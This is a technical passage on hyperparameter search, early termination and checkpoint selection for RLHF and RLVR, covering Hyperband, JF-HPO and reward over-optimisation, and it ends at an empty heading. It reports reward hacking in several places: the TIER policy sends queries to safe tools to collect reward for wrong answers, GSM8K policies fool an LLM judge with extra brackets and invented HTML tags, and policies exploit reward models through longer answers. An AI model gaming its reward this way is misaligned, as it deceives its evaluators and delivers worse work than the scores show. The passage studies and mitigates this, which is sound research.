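The whole search takes 2,430 steps, a ninth of the cost of finishing every trial. (This assumes that survivors resume from a checkpoint. If they start again at each stage, it takes 3,240.)

Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, give a condition for when a cut is safe. Suppose every trial's score at step $r$ lies within $\gamma(r)$ of its final score. Two trials with final scores $S_1 > S_2$ are then certain to be in the right order once

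$$\gamma(r) < \frac{S_1 - S_2}{2}$$

Stopping trials early can identify collapsing configurations, but it can't reliably identify the better of two good configurations when the difference is small. An early cut can separate trials that would finish with win rates of 62% and 60% only if both are already within 1 point of their final values. That is very unlikely at step 30, and a win rate measured on 200 prompts also has a standard error of 3.5 points.

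The team rarely knows $\gamma$ in advance, so it doesn't know whether to start many trials and cut early or start few and cut late. Hyperband does both, by running successive halving several times with different starting numbers. For a full run of 810 steps and a shortest trial of 10, its schedule is:

| Trials started | First cut after | Trials that reach step 810 |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 10 steps | 1 |
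| 27 | 30 steps | 1 |
| 9 | 90 steps | 1 |
| 6 | 270 steps | 2 |
| 5 | no cut | 5 |

The last row is plain random search, which limits how much slower Hyperband can be. *Hyperband* proves that the method is slower than random search by at most a constant factor, as *DEHB* (2021) points out. That factor is about five here, because the five rows use roughly equal compute. In a test on a small image classifier, the 27-trial row did best and the full schedule did nearly as well. On three other image tasks, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search. None of these tests involved reinforcement learning.

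Successive halving has to wait for the slowest trial in each stage, which causes delays in RLHF because policies that write longer answers take longer to train. The asynchronous version, ASHA, promotes a trial as soon as it is in the top third of those finished so far. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, estimate that about $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ trials in the first stage are wrongly promoted. That is about 30 of the 300 promotions in a search with 900 trials, but about 5 of the 9 in a search with 27, so ASHA looks better suited to very large searches than to the few dozen trials of a typical RLHF comparison.

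Population-based training goes further and changes hyperparameters during a run. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) train a group of models in parallel. At regular intervals, a weak model copies the weights and hyperparameters of a stronger one, then alters the hyperparameters slightly. The search therefore produces a schedule of settings, and a team that wants to retrain the winner with fresh seeds has to replay that schedule or repeat the whole search. The copying is also greedy, since it favours immediate improvement, and *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) warns that this can hurt performance later in training. Good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for a long time, but a model that lowers it early may improve at once and be copied across the population.

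*LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses language model agents to make these decisions. One agent proposed new settings for GRPO from saved checkpoints, while another compared each training phase with the best finished strategy every 15 minutes. The second agent stopped 62.1% of phases early, saving an estimated 40% to 60% of GPU time. That saving doesn't show how many of the stopped phases would have caught up. In the best strategy for chemistry problems, validation accuracy dipped from 33.2% to 32.8% in the fourth phase before reaching 35.6% in the fifth. A rule requiring improvement in every phase would have discarded this strategy, even though the dip is well within the noise for 500 validation questions.

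### When learning curves cross

All these methods rely on early rank predicting final rank. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) notes that successive halving assumes the learning curves it discards would not later cross the surviving ones. The same paper favours discarding ordinary neural networks after a single pass through the data, which can only work if few curves cross. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves for classical machine learning, compared successive halving on learners whose curves rarely cross and learners whose curves cross often. Successive halving's choices were significantly further from the best available when curves crossed often.

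For reinforcement learning, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a learning curve by

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $C$ is compute, $R_0$ the starting score, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and $B$ the steepness. Take two invented configurations with $B = 1$ and a starting win rate of 50%. One is fast, with a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint at step 30. The other is slow, with a ceiling of 66% and a midpoint at step 300.

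| Configuration | Step 30 | Step 90 | Step 270 | Step 810 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | **55.0** | **57.5** | **59.0** | 59.6 |
| Slow | 51.5 | 53.7 | 57.6 | **61.7** |

The curves cross at step 420. All three cuts in the 27-trial schedule come earlier, so each favours the configuration that ends up worse.

Khatri and colleagues report the same pattern among real training recipes, some of which look better with little compute but fall behind when the fitted curves are extended to more compute. They also found that the loss functions GSPO and CISPO had much higher ceilings than DAPO's, a GRPO variant with a wider upper clipping limit. Li's low scores for GSPO and CISPO came from checkpoints taken a third of the way through training, which is too early to rule out either method.

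The clearest example is *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to combine software tools, using three algorithms with the same reward and hyperparameters. Code computed the reward by checking whether the tool calls were correctly formatted, matched the tools' specifications and ran, and whether the final answer was correct.

| Algorithm | Training reward | Final accuracy |
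|---|---|---|
| DAPO | about 0.9 by step 100 | 93.2% |
| Batch-normalised GRPO | near its ceiling by step 200 | **98.6%** |
| Standard GRPO | 0.72–0.75 from step 100 to 350, rising towards 0.9 after step 400 | 97.2% |

Stopping weak runs at step 300 could have discarded standard GRPO, which finished 4 points ahead of DAPO. Keeping only the leader at step 100 would have kept DAPO, which finished last of the three. With 766 test questions, the 4-point gap is more than three standard errors, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. The choice of seed is a more likely explanation, because each algorithm had only one run. The published reward curves are smoothed, so GRPO's rise may have begun somewhat before step 400.

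It is unclear whether such late jumps are common with learned rewards. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that GRPO had to explore for a long time before it found a strategy for combining tools. A learned reward for helpful answers usually changes more gradually and may lead to fewer sudden discoveries. A more ordinary reason to expect crossings in RLHF is that a low learning rate moves the policy slowly. In the grid of Spangher and colleagues, 33 of the 48 winning learning rates were the lowest value tried. Stopping the weakest runs after a few dozen steps would probably have removed many of those winners.

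One remedy is to rank trials by their predicted final scores instead of their current ones. *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a trained predictor to estimate final accuracy from runs cut short in the supervised stage. Another way is to fit the formula above, but Khatri and colleagues usually leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours to get a stable fit, and few academic teams have that much compute for an entire trial. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a more basic difficulty. A curve that levels off and one that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute both fitted its early data well, and which one better predicted later scores varied between runs and benchmarks.

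### JF-HPO: searching on a smaller model

JF-HPO (joint fidelity hyperparameter optimisation) uses less compute per trial by shortening trials and running them on a smaller model. Chen, Xiao and colleagues tested it with GRPO on maths and multiple-choice questions in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The rewards came from checking answers, so this is evidence about RLVR.

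The search uses a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to predict how untried configurations will score. It picks the one with the highest expected improvement per unit of time and uses it to train a small model of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters from the same family as the target. Training budgets grow as in successive halving, and the surviving configurations resume from their checkpoints. The search trains the target model only at the full budget. It covers the learning rate (from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵) and its schedule, two clipping settings, the KL coefficient and the number of answers per prompt.

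A trial ends early if any of these conditions holds for five consecutive steps:

- The KL term rises by more than 15% per step.
- The training reward falls by more than 10% per step.
- The training reward stays at zero.

Five such rises at least double the KL term, and five such falls remove at least 41% of the reward. Chen and colleagues chose strict thresholds to avoid stopping promising trials. However, KL distance starts at zero, so it can double several times while the policy has hardly changed. The KL rule could therefore stop a healthy run that is learning quickly in its first steps.

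Each search method had 48 hours. Random search trained every configuration in full, while BOHB combined Hyperband with a statistical model like the one in JF-HPO. The default settings came from VeRL, the training software. These are average accuracies over four tasks:

| Target model | VeRL defaults | Random search | BOHB | JF-HPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 64.8% | 71.8% | **73.0%** |
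| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.9% | 77.6% | 78.1% | **79.7%** |
| Qwen 3 14B | 81.2% | – | – | **82.9%** |

JF-HPO beat the two search methods in 14 of 16 comparisons on individual tasks, tied one and lost one. The paper's headline figure, a relative gain of 5.8% to 111.6% over the defaults, matches only the Llama model's results. That model's accuracy on competition maths rose from 23.0% to 48.6%. The gains were 3.2% to 7.9% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 2% on the 14-billion-parameter one.

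Most of the advantage seems to come from running more trials. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, an average trial with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took 8.80 hours under random search, 2.20 under BOHB and 0.59 under JF-HPO, 14.9 times as fast as random search. That allows about 5, 22 and 81 trials respectively in 48 hours, ignoring full-size training at the end. This is a fair test of the search methods given equal time, but 5 trials give little evidence of how well random search works in general.

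The results have no repeated seeds or error bars. On GSM8K, the settings BOHB chose scored 81.7% and the untuned defaults scored 83.5%, so a 48-hour search could end up worse than no search. JF-HPO scored 88.2%. It scored 86.4% without the early-termination rules and 86.9% without the small model. With about 1,320 test problems, the standard error of each difference is about 1.3 points before any variation between seeds, so neither the rules nor the small model has a clearly demonstrated effect. Removing the ability to resume from checkpoints lowered the score more, by 3.3 points.

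Chen and colleagues tested whether the settings that work best on a small model also work best on a large one. They trained five random configurations at both 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.90 and a Kendall correlation of 0.80, which means the two rankings differed only by one swapped pair of neighbours. Random orderings would agree at least that well about 4% of the time (5 in 120). The result is encouraging, but some of the five configurations may have been terrible and therefore easy to rank at any size, whereas a search has to rank the good ones.

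However, learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶ could work well on the small model but cause the large one to overfit. The learning rate and clipping range affected the results most, but they transferred less reliably than the KL coefficient, which hardly affected the results. Li found that the ranking of methods can change with model size, which is a further problem for comparisons. A team can use the small model to rule out bad regions of the search space, but it should search the learning rate again, separately for each method, on the model it intends to report.

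### When the rule reads a proxy reward

In RLVR, a higher reward usually means that the policy solves more problems. In RLHF, a high proxy reward can also mean that the policy has learned to exploit the reward model, for example by writing longer answers if the reward model scores them higher. A rule that keeps the trials with the highest proxy reward then favours policies that do this.

The shrinkage formula from earlier gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose the true quality of the configurations has a standard deviation of 1, and exploitation adds an independent amount to the proxy reward, also with a standard deviation of 1, so the proxy reward has a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 27 trials will on average be 2.83 above the mean in proxy reward, but only half of that, 1.41, is real quality. Selecting on true quality would have gained 2.00. Retraining the winner with fresh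 seeds removes luck but doesn't help here, because a configuration that encourages exploitation will probably do so again. The loss is larger if exploitation also makes the answers worse, as in over-optimisation.

JF-HPO's stopping rules would miss much of this reward exploitation. The reward rule stops trials whose reward falls, but a policy that exploits the reward model has a rising reward. The KL rule responds only to sudden jumps. A KL distance that grows by 5% a step never triggers the rule, even though the distance is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

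Programmatic rewards can also mislead a termination rule. In one *TIER* experiment, the reward counted whether tool calls ran but not whether they matched the tools' specifications. The policy learned to send most queries to a few safe tools that always ran, and it collected reward for wrong answers. Overall accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 66.2% under a simpler reward that ignored execution. A termination rule based on the execution reward would have let those runs continue.

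The remedy is to rank trials at each cut by a gold reward or a judged win rate, on prompts reserved for selection. This is also the only way to use one rule for PPO and DPO, because DPO has no reward model in training and its loss is on a different scale from PPO's. KL distance is better used as a warning than as a score for ranking trials. Fang and colleagues saw the KL term jump 16-fold while answers grew from 1,630 to 2,278 tokens and validation accuracy stayed flat. Their agent raised the KL penalty instead of abandoning the run.

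### Crashed and diverged runs

Some trials end because the software crashes, the numbers overflow or the policy collapses into repetition. Researchers often leave such runs out of the results, which makes an unstable method look better than it is. For example, if all ten runs of method A reach a win rate of 60%, while seven runs of method B reach 63% and three diverge, B looks better only when the three diverged runs are left out.

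| How B's failures count | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 60.0 | **63.0** |
| As the SFT model, with a win rate of 50% | **60.0** | 59.1 |
| As collapsed policies, with a win rate of 5% | **60.0** | 45.6 |

The 50% figure applies to a user who would notice the failure and fall back on the SFT model, and the 5% figure to one who would deploy the policy unchecked. The median over runs would not show the failures, since B's median is 63% in every row. B can still be the better choice for someone with a larger budget. If a user makes three runs and keeps the best, all three fail only 2.7% of the time, and the expected score is 62.6% with the SFT model as fallback. The paper therefore needs to report the failure rate along with the scores.

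A machine breakdown is not the method's fault, so the team can rerun the same configuration and seed and note that it did so. A numerical overflow counts as a result, and so does a run that exceeds its time limit because the policy writes ever longer answers. The team should write down this distinction before it sees any scores, because otherwise it will be tempted to blame the hardware whenever its favoured method fails.

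Automated searches can lose failures too. In JF-HPO's published pseudocode, a trial that triggers a stopping rule ends before the step that records its result. If the real code does the same, the statistical model gets no data showing that the region is bad, and the search may keep proposing similar settings. *LLMZero* repairs failed runs and then prunes the failed branch from its search tree. That makes sense for finding one good policy, but a comparison of methods needs a count of the repairs. Kulkarni and colleagues disclose that they used further compute on preliminary and discarded experiments left out of the paper, which is more than most papers disclose. A reader still can't tell whether those runs failed more often under one algorithm than another.

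### Termination rules that stay fair

The least fair design puts the trials of both methods into one pool and keeps the best third. In the *TIER* example, that would have removed standard GRPO because it learned slowly. Trials should compete only with other trials of the same method. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning algorithms outside language models, gave every algorithm its own search of 250 trials. From the second of five evaluations onwards, it stopped any trial that scored below the median of earlier trials at the same point. Every trial therefore ran for at least 40% of its full length, whereas the 27-trial schedule makes its first cut after 4%.

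When each method is searched separately, a slow-starting method's runs are not stopped because another method improves faster, but its best configurations can still lose to its own faster-starting ones. If method A's best configurations lead from the start and method B's best ones start slowly, the same stopping schedule will keep A's and discard B's. The team can check for this by training a few configurations of each method to the end and seeing how early their ranking settles. Both methods should then use the same cutoff, set late enough for the method whose ranking settles later. If neither ranking settles until near the end, early stopping has little benefit, and the team is better off running fewer trials to completion.

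Rules that stop only obvious failures are safer. A run with overflowing numbers or meaningless output will rarely recover, whichever algorithm produced it. Zero reward is a less reliable sign of failure, because a method that explores for a long time may get no reward at first on a hard task.

Teams that do cut more aggressively can finish a random sample of the stopped trials to see whether any would have beaten the winner. If a fifth of the stopped trials would have, finishing five reveals at least one 67% of the time, and finishing ten does so 89% of the time. In the 27-trial example, finishing five trials dropped at step 30 takes 3,900 steps, more than the search itself. The search and this check together still take less than a third of the steps needed to run all 27 trials to the end.

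## Choosing the point at which training stops

A run selected in the hyperparameter search produces many checkpoints, and the team will report one of them. When the reward comes from a learned model, the last checkpoint may be far from the best, because over-optimisation makes the answers worse while the training reward keeps rising. Two equally good methods can therefore get very different published scores if one passes its best point sooner.

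### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking quality throughout training with human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of those pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, recording the proxy and gold scores during training.

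They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, draws $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With $d$ as the square root of the KL distance from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

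where zero is the initial policy's score. The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses (this $\beta$ is not the KL weight). Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best stopping points:

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, gold reward under RL peaks at 1.79 when $d = 4.48$, a KL distance of 20 nats. It falls to 0.79 at $d = 10$, and beyond about $d = 12.2$ the policy is worse than the model it started from. For best-of-$n$, the same coefficients give a peak of 0.625 at $d = 1.25$. The KL distance for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so this peak corresponds to choosing from about 12 answers. The two peak rewards aren't comparable, because each method has its own fitted coefficients.

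Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying several. They settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The RL formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. The gold model, the proxies and the policies all came from the GPT-3 family, so the gold and proxy models may share errors that human raters would not make.

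The peak moves when the reward model changes. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and nearly the same $\alpha$. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the peak to 2.24 and moves it from 20 to 41 nats. A stopping step that suits one reward model may therefore be much too early for another. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance, though two sizes are too few to establish a rule.

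Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall, because under the shrinkage formula used earlier for noisy runs, a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward, even if the gain is smaller than it looks.

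Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy can earn a high proxy reward on new prompts too, so measuring proxy reward on held-out prompts won't reveal the problem, though a second reward model sometimes will. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in reward from the first model no longer carried over to the second.

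### Equally good methods at different speeds

In PPO runs without a penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Suppose methods A and B both follow the RL curve above, but $d$ rises by 1 every 100 steps under A and by 0.5 under B. Their gold rewards are:

| Method | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,000 |
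|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1.45** | **1.78** | **1.70** | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.68 | **1.78** | **1.78** |

Method A scores higher until about step 610, and B scores higher after that. A paper with 400-step runs would recommend A, while one with 1,000-step runs would report a score for B more than twice A's. Both methods reach the same best checkpoint, A at step 448 and B at step 896. The proxy reward shows neither the decline after that checkpoint nor the change in lead, because it grows roughly in proportion to $d$ and is higher for A throughout.

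The stopping point doesn't need to be precise, because the gold reward curve is fairly flat near its peak. Gold reward stays within 5% of the peak from $d = 3.1$ to $d = 6.0$ (about 10 to 36 nats). For method A, that range covers roughly steps 315 to 595, so saving a checkpoint every 100 steps would be enough. Large drops in gold reward come from training far beyond the peak.

### Four rules for choosing a checkpoint

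Teams can keep the last checkpoint, the one with the highest proxy reward, or the one with the highest gold or validation score. They can also compare methods at equal KL distance. To see what each rule does, we can add a method C whose $d$ rises as fast as A's, but only two thirds of that movement affects quality. The rest changes the wording without affecting the reward or the reader. All three methods can reach 1.79.

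| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step (1,000), also the highest proxy reward | 0.79 | **1.78** | 1.61 |
| Highest gold reward | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Equal KL distance, 20 nats | **1.79** | **1.79** | 1.68 |
| Equal KL distance, 100 nats | 0.79 | not reached | **1.61** |

Evaluating the checkpoint from the last training step favours the method whose speed happens to suit the length of the run. This rule leaks no test information if the team fixes the length in advance. But if the team sees test scores at 500 and 1,000 steps and then chooses 500, it has used the test set to select a checkpoint.

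**Choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward** in RL usually means choosing the last one or one close to it. This rule leaks no information about the test, provided the reward model wasn't trained on any test material. It is still a poor rule for a learned reward, because it favours checkpoints that exploit the reward model, as it also does when used for early termination.

**Choosing the checkpoint with the highest gold or validation score** is the only one of the four rules that correctly gives a tie in the example, and it suits a claim about tuned performance. If the team publishes the same score it used for selection, the selection leaks into the result, and a method with more saved checkpoints gets more chances at a lucky score. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes that luck, but not any bias in the judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in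 Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) cites earlier work in which DPO's answers kept getting longer after the true win rate had stopped improving. A judge biased toward long answers would pick a late checkpoint from such a run and also score it highly on the new prompts. A different judge, or human raters, should therefore do the final test.

**Equal KL distance.** This rule favours methods that gain the most reward per unit of KL, and the winner can depend on the distance chosen. C comes last at 20 nats but easily beats A at 100. If the team picks the distance after seeing the test curves, information from the test set leaks into the comparison. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much different algorithms have optimised, because RL uses far more of it than best-of-$n$. Best-of-$n$ would need about 1.4 billion answers to match the 20 nats of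 the RL peak above. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although RL peaked higher. That comparison needs a shared reward model, so it doesn't extend easily to DPO.

Comparing methods at equal KL makes sense when distance from the SFT model is itself undesirable, for instance when a team wants to preserve abilities that model already has. Even then, the methods must use the same estimator. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that the usual sample estimate, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is noisy and can be negative. It averages half the square of that logarithm instead. The two estimates agree well only when the policies are close. Suppose every token of a 100-token answer has a log-ratio of 0.2. The usual estimate for the whole answer is 20 nats. The squared version gives 2 if it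 is applied to each token and summed, and 200 if it is applied to the whole answer at once. Two policies reported at 20 nats in different papers may therefore be at very different distances from their SFT models.

### Whether a KL penalty does more than early stopping

A KL penalty and early stopping both keep the policy near the reference model, and researchers disagree about whether the penalty adds anything. Gao and colleagues trained PPO with several penalty weights and found that all the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL distance. The penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier, an effect they call "akin to early stopping".

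On that view, the penalty weight is a choice of stopping point. Suppose the proxy reward is roughly $a\,d$ and the penalty is $\lambda d^2$. Their difference is largest at

$$d = \frac{a}{2\lambda}$$

With $a = 1$, a weight of 0.112 would make the policy settle at the gold peak, $d = 4.48$. Doubling the weight would lower the final gold reward from 1.79 to 1.52, and halving it would lower the reward to 1.10, so a penalty that is too weak reduces the reward more than one that is too strong. A well-chosen penalty also makes the last-step rule much safer, because the policy stays near its peak instead of passing it. Comparing penalised and unpenalised methods at the last step of a long run is therefore unfair to the unpenalised one.

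Lambert states that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though training may take more steps to get there, but gives no experiment to support this. The claim conflicts with the result of Gao and colleagues, who found that a higher penalty gave no measurable gain in gold reward at a given distance. It did increase the proxy reward, so the gap between proxy and gold grew. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a KL threshold, but it relies on Gao and colleagues for evidence. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's defaults.

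Newer experiments give reasons to doubt that the two are equivalent. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, first tested reference resets, which replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, the best policy after $i$ resets is the same as the best policy under a fixed reference and a penalty $i$ times weaker. On TL;DR summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, however, resets reached higher gold rewards than any fixed penalty weight when plotted against KL distance. If the penalty only determined where training ended up, a weaker fixed penalty should have done equally well.

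So the reward–KL frontier, the best gold reward available at each KL distance, depends on how the policy is trained as well as on the reward model. GRPO with resets also had a higher win rate than ordinary GRPO on three of the four models tested, by 8 to 16 points, and trailed by half a point on the fourth. These results don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, because they compared fixed penalties and never tried resets.

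Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the shape of the reward around the policy. If a tiny change to an answer produces a large jump in reward, the reward model is probably wrong, because true quality rarely changes so abruptly. They found that resets led training towards flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate. The flattening came mostly after the training reward had levelled off, so a team that stops at the first plateau would miss most of it.

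They then aimed for flat regions explicitly. Gradient regularisation subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the policy gradient from the objective, which discourages training from settling where the reward is steep. The theory behind it assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have, and it doesn't rule out regions that are flat but wrong. The test used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano supplying the preferences and judging the results:

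| Win rate against reference answers | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| RL without regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| RL with KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| RL with penalty and reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| RL with gradient regularisation | **18.5%** | **29.2%** | **59.2%** |

Ackermann and colleagues stopped the runs early according to their training win rate. The KL penalty is ahead of early stopping by 4 to 9 points (second and third rows), which suggests that the penalty does more than early stopping does.

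There are other possible reasons for that lead. The researchers searched for the best penalty weight, and the unregularised runs had no such setting, so they probably had fewer trials. Only the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment was repeated, with three different SFT and reward models. A fast run's peak can also fall between two saved checkpoints and be missed. The algorithm may matter too. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, which slows the growth of KL distance. Ackermann and colleagues used a GRPO variant with a single update per batch, where clipping has no effect. An explicit penalty would make more difference there, which could reconcile the two results, though neither experiment tested this.

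The value of a penalty also depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on GSM8K with rewards from either a program that checked the answer and its format (RLVR) or a small language model that graded the answer with access to the correct solution.

| Test accuracy after training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
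| Program, 0.5B model | 52.1% | 44.2% | **56.2%** |
| Program, 1.5B model | 72.9% | 72.4% | **75.7%** |
| Language model judge, 0.5B model | 20.7% | 24.2% | **41.0%** |
| Language model judge, 1.5B model | 1.9% | 55.5% | **67.8%** |

The KL penalty was useless or harmful with the program, but with the judge it prevented the larger model from collapsing. Policies trained without the penalty had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. On the smaller model, true accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's score rose, so an earlier checkpoint would have narrowed the gap between the columns. The gradient also grew as the exploitation began. A team without a gold score might use this growth as a signal to stop, although it would miss exploitation in a flat region.

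The judge behaves more like a learned reward model than the program does, so its two rows are the better guide for RLHF. Conclusions from RLVR that a KL penalty is unnecessary probably don't apply to RLHF.

Another objection to any KL limit is that it treats all directions away from the reference model alike, although a reward model may be reliable far away in one direction and unreliable close by in another. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) instead uses the policy that produced the reward model's training data to model which answers the reward model can judge. Its method avoided over-optimisation at larger KL distances than KL penalties of various strengths did. If that result holds up, comparing methods at the same small KL distance would hide most of such a method's advantage, which appears at larger distances.

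When comparing methods, it seems safest to tune the penalty weight and the stopping point separately for each one. Gao and colleagues' result makes the penalty look redundant for PPO in one set-up, but the AlpacaFarm results are too large to ignore for GRPO.

### Offline methods and the number of epochs

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. As KL distance grew, the win rate rose and then fell, much as it does in RL. IPO was less prone to this than DPO and SLiC, and the smallest model was the most affected.

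The RL formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted them about as well as the RL formula. The results therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they do not show which of these two formulas describes the curve.

With offline methods, researchers choose when to stop mainly by setting the number of epochs, or passes through the preference data. Even one epoch can be far too long. With a small $\beta$, which allows a large KL distance, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate in the first quarter of the epoch and got worse afterwards. A team that compares only one epoch with three would miss that peak.

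The number of epochs and $\beta$ both affect how far the policy ends up from the reference model, so a search over $\beta$ at a fixed number of epochs is also a search for a stopping point. Such a search can make small values of $\beta$ look worse than they are, because those runs pass their peak soonest. This could explain why ordinary DPO did badly at the smallest values of $\beta$ in *GAW-PO*. Evaluating earlier checkpoints from those runs would test this explanation.

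DPO's training statistics don't help to find the peak. Rafailov and colleagues compared win rates with the training loss and with how often the policy's implicit reward ranked the preferred answer first. For DPO and SLiC, ranking accuracy had little or no relationship with win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss didn't predict win rate any better. A team that keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, as is normal in supervised learning, therefore has little reason to expect that checkpoint to be the best policy. To find the best one, the team has to generate answers from several checkpoints and have them judged, which adds some work to a method known for avoiding generation.

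Penalising length doesn't remove the need for early stopping either. A version of DPO with a length penalty had a higher length-corrected win rate, but it still over-optimised.

Equal epochs are also a poor basis for comparing DPO with PPO, because a second epoch of DPO reuses the same answers, while a second epoch of PPO generates fresh answers to the same prompts. A checkpoint from a quarter of the way through an epoch may differ from the end of a run planned to be that short, because many schedules lower the learning rate towards the end. A team that finds an early peak should therefore retrain with the shorter schedule before reporting the result. Drawing on the DPO experiments of late 2023, Interconnects similarly advised readers to save checkpoints frequently.

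### Repeated rounds of feedback

Another way to delay the peak is to update the reward model. In iterated RLHF, a team collects new preferences on the current policy's answers, retrains the reward model and optimises the policy again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, the final gold reward is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

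With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $d = 10$, one round gives 0.79 and four rounds give 6.33. The calculation assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, the distances add up and the coefficients stay the same.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy against small proxy reward models and scored it with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They ran four rounds of 6,000 PPO steps, with eight seeds for nearly every variant. After the first round, gold reward was negative at KL distances above about 200 nats. After the fourth, it stayed positive at high KL distances if each round had restarted from the SFT model. The frontier of gold reward against KL distance improved with each round, but the gains shrank after the third and some over-optimisation remained.

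Training the reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked best, and by the fourth round that meant four times as much data. Variants that kept the amount of data constant also improved, so the extra data can't account for the whole gain. The curves pool checkpoints from all seeds by KL distance, so the averages at high distances include only the runs that got that far.

Restarting from the SFT model in every round was the most reliable choice. Continuing from the previous policy, as the formula assumes, did worst. Policies trained this way over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

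Stopping too late may cause this problem. In the worked example, each of the four rounds covers a distance of 2.5, ending well before the peak at 4.48. Wolf and colleagues ran a fixed number of steps with a very weak KL penalty, and their policies went past the peak. They stress early stopping for teams that don't restart from the SFT model. Mixing the weights of the old and new policies between rounds steadily improved results on average, but the most over-optimised seeds did not recover. Stopping late in one round can therefore harm later rounds, whereas in ordinary RLHF the team can go back to an earlier checkpoint.

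### Checkpoints in released models

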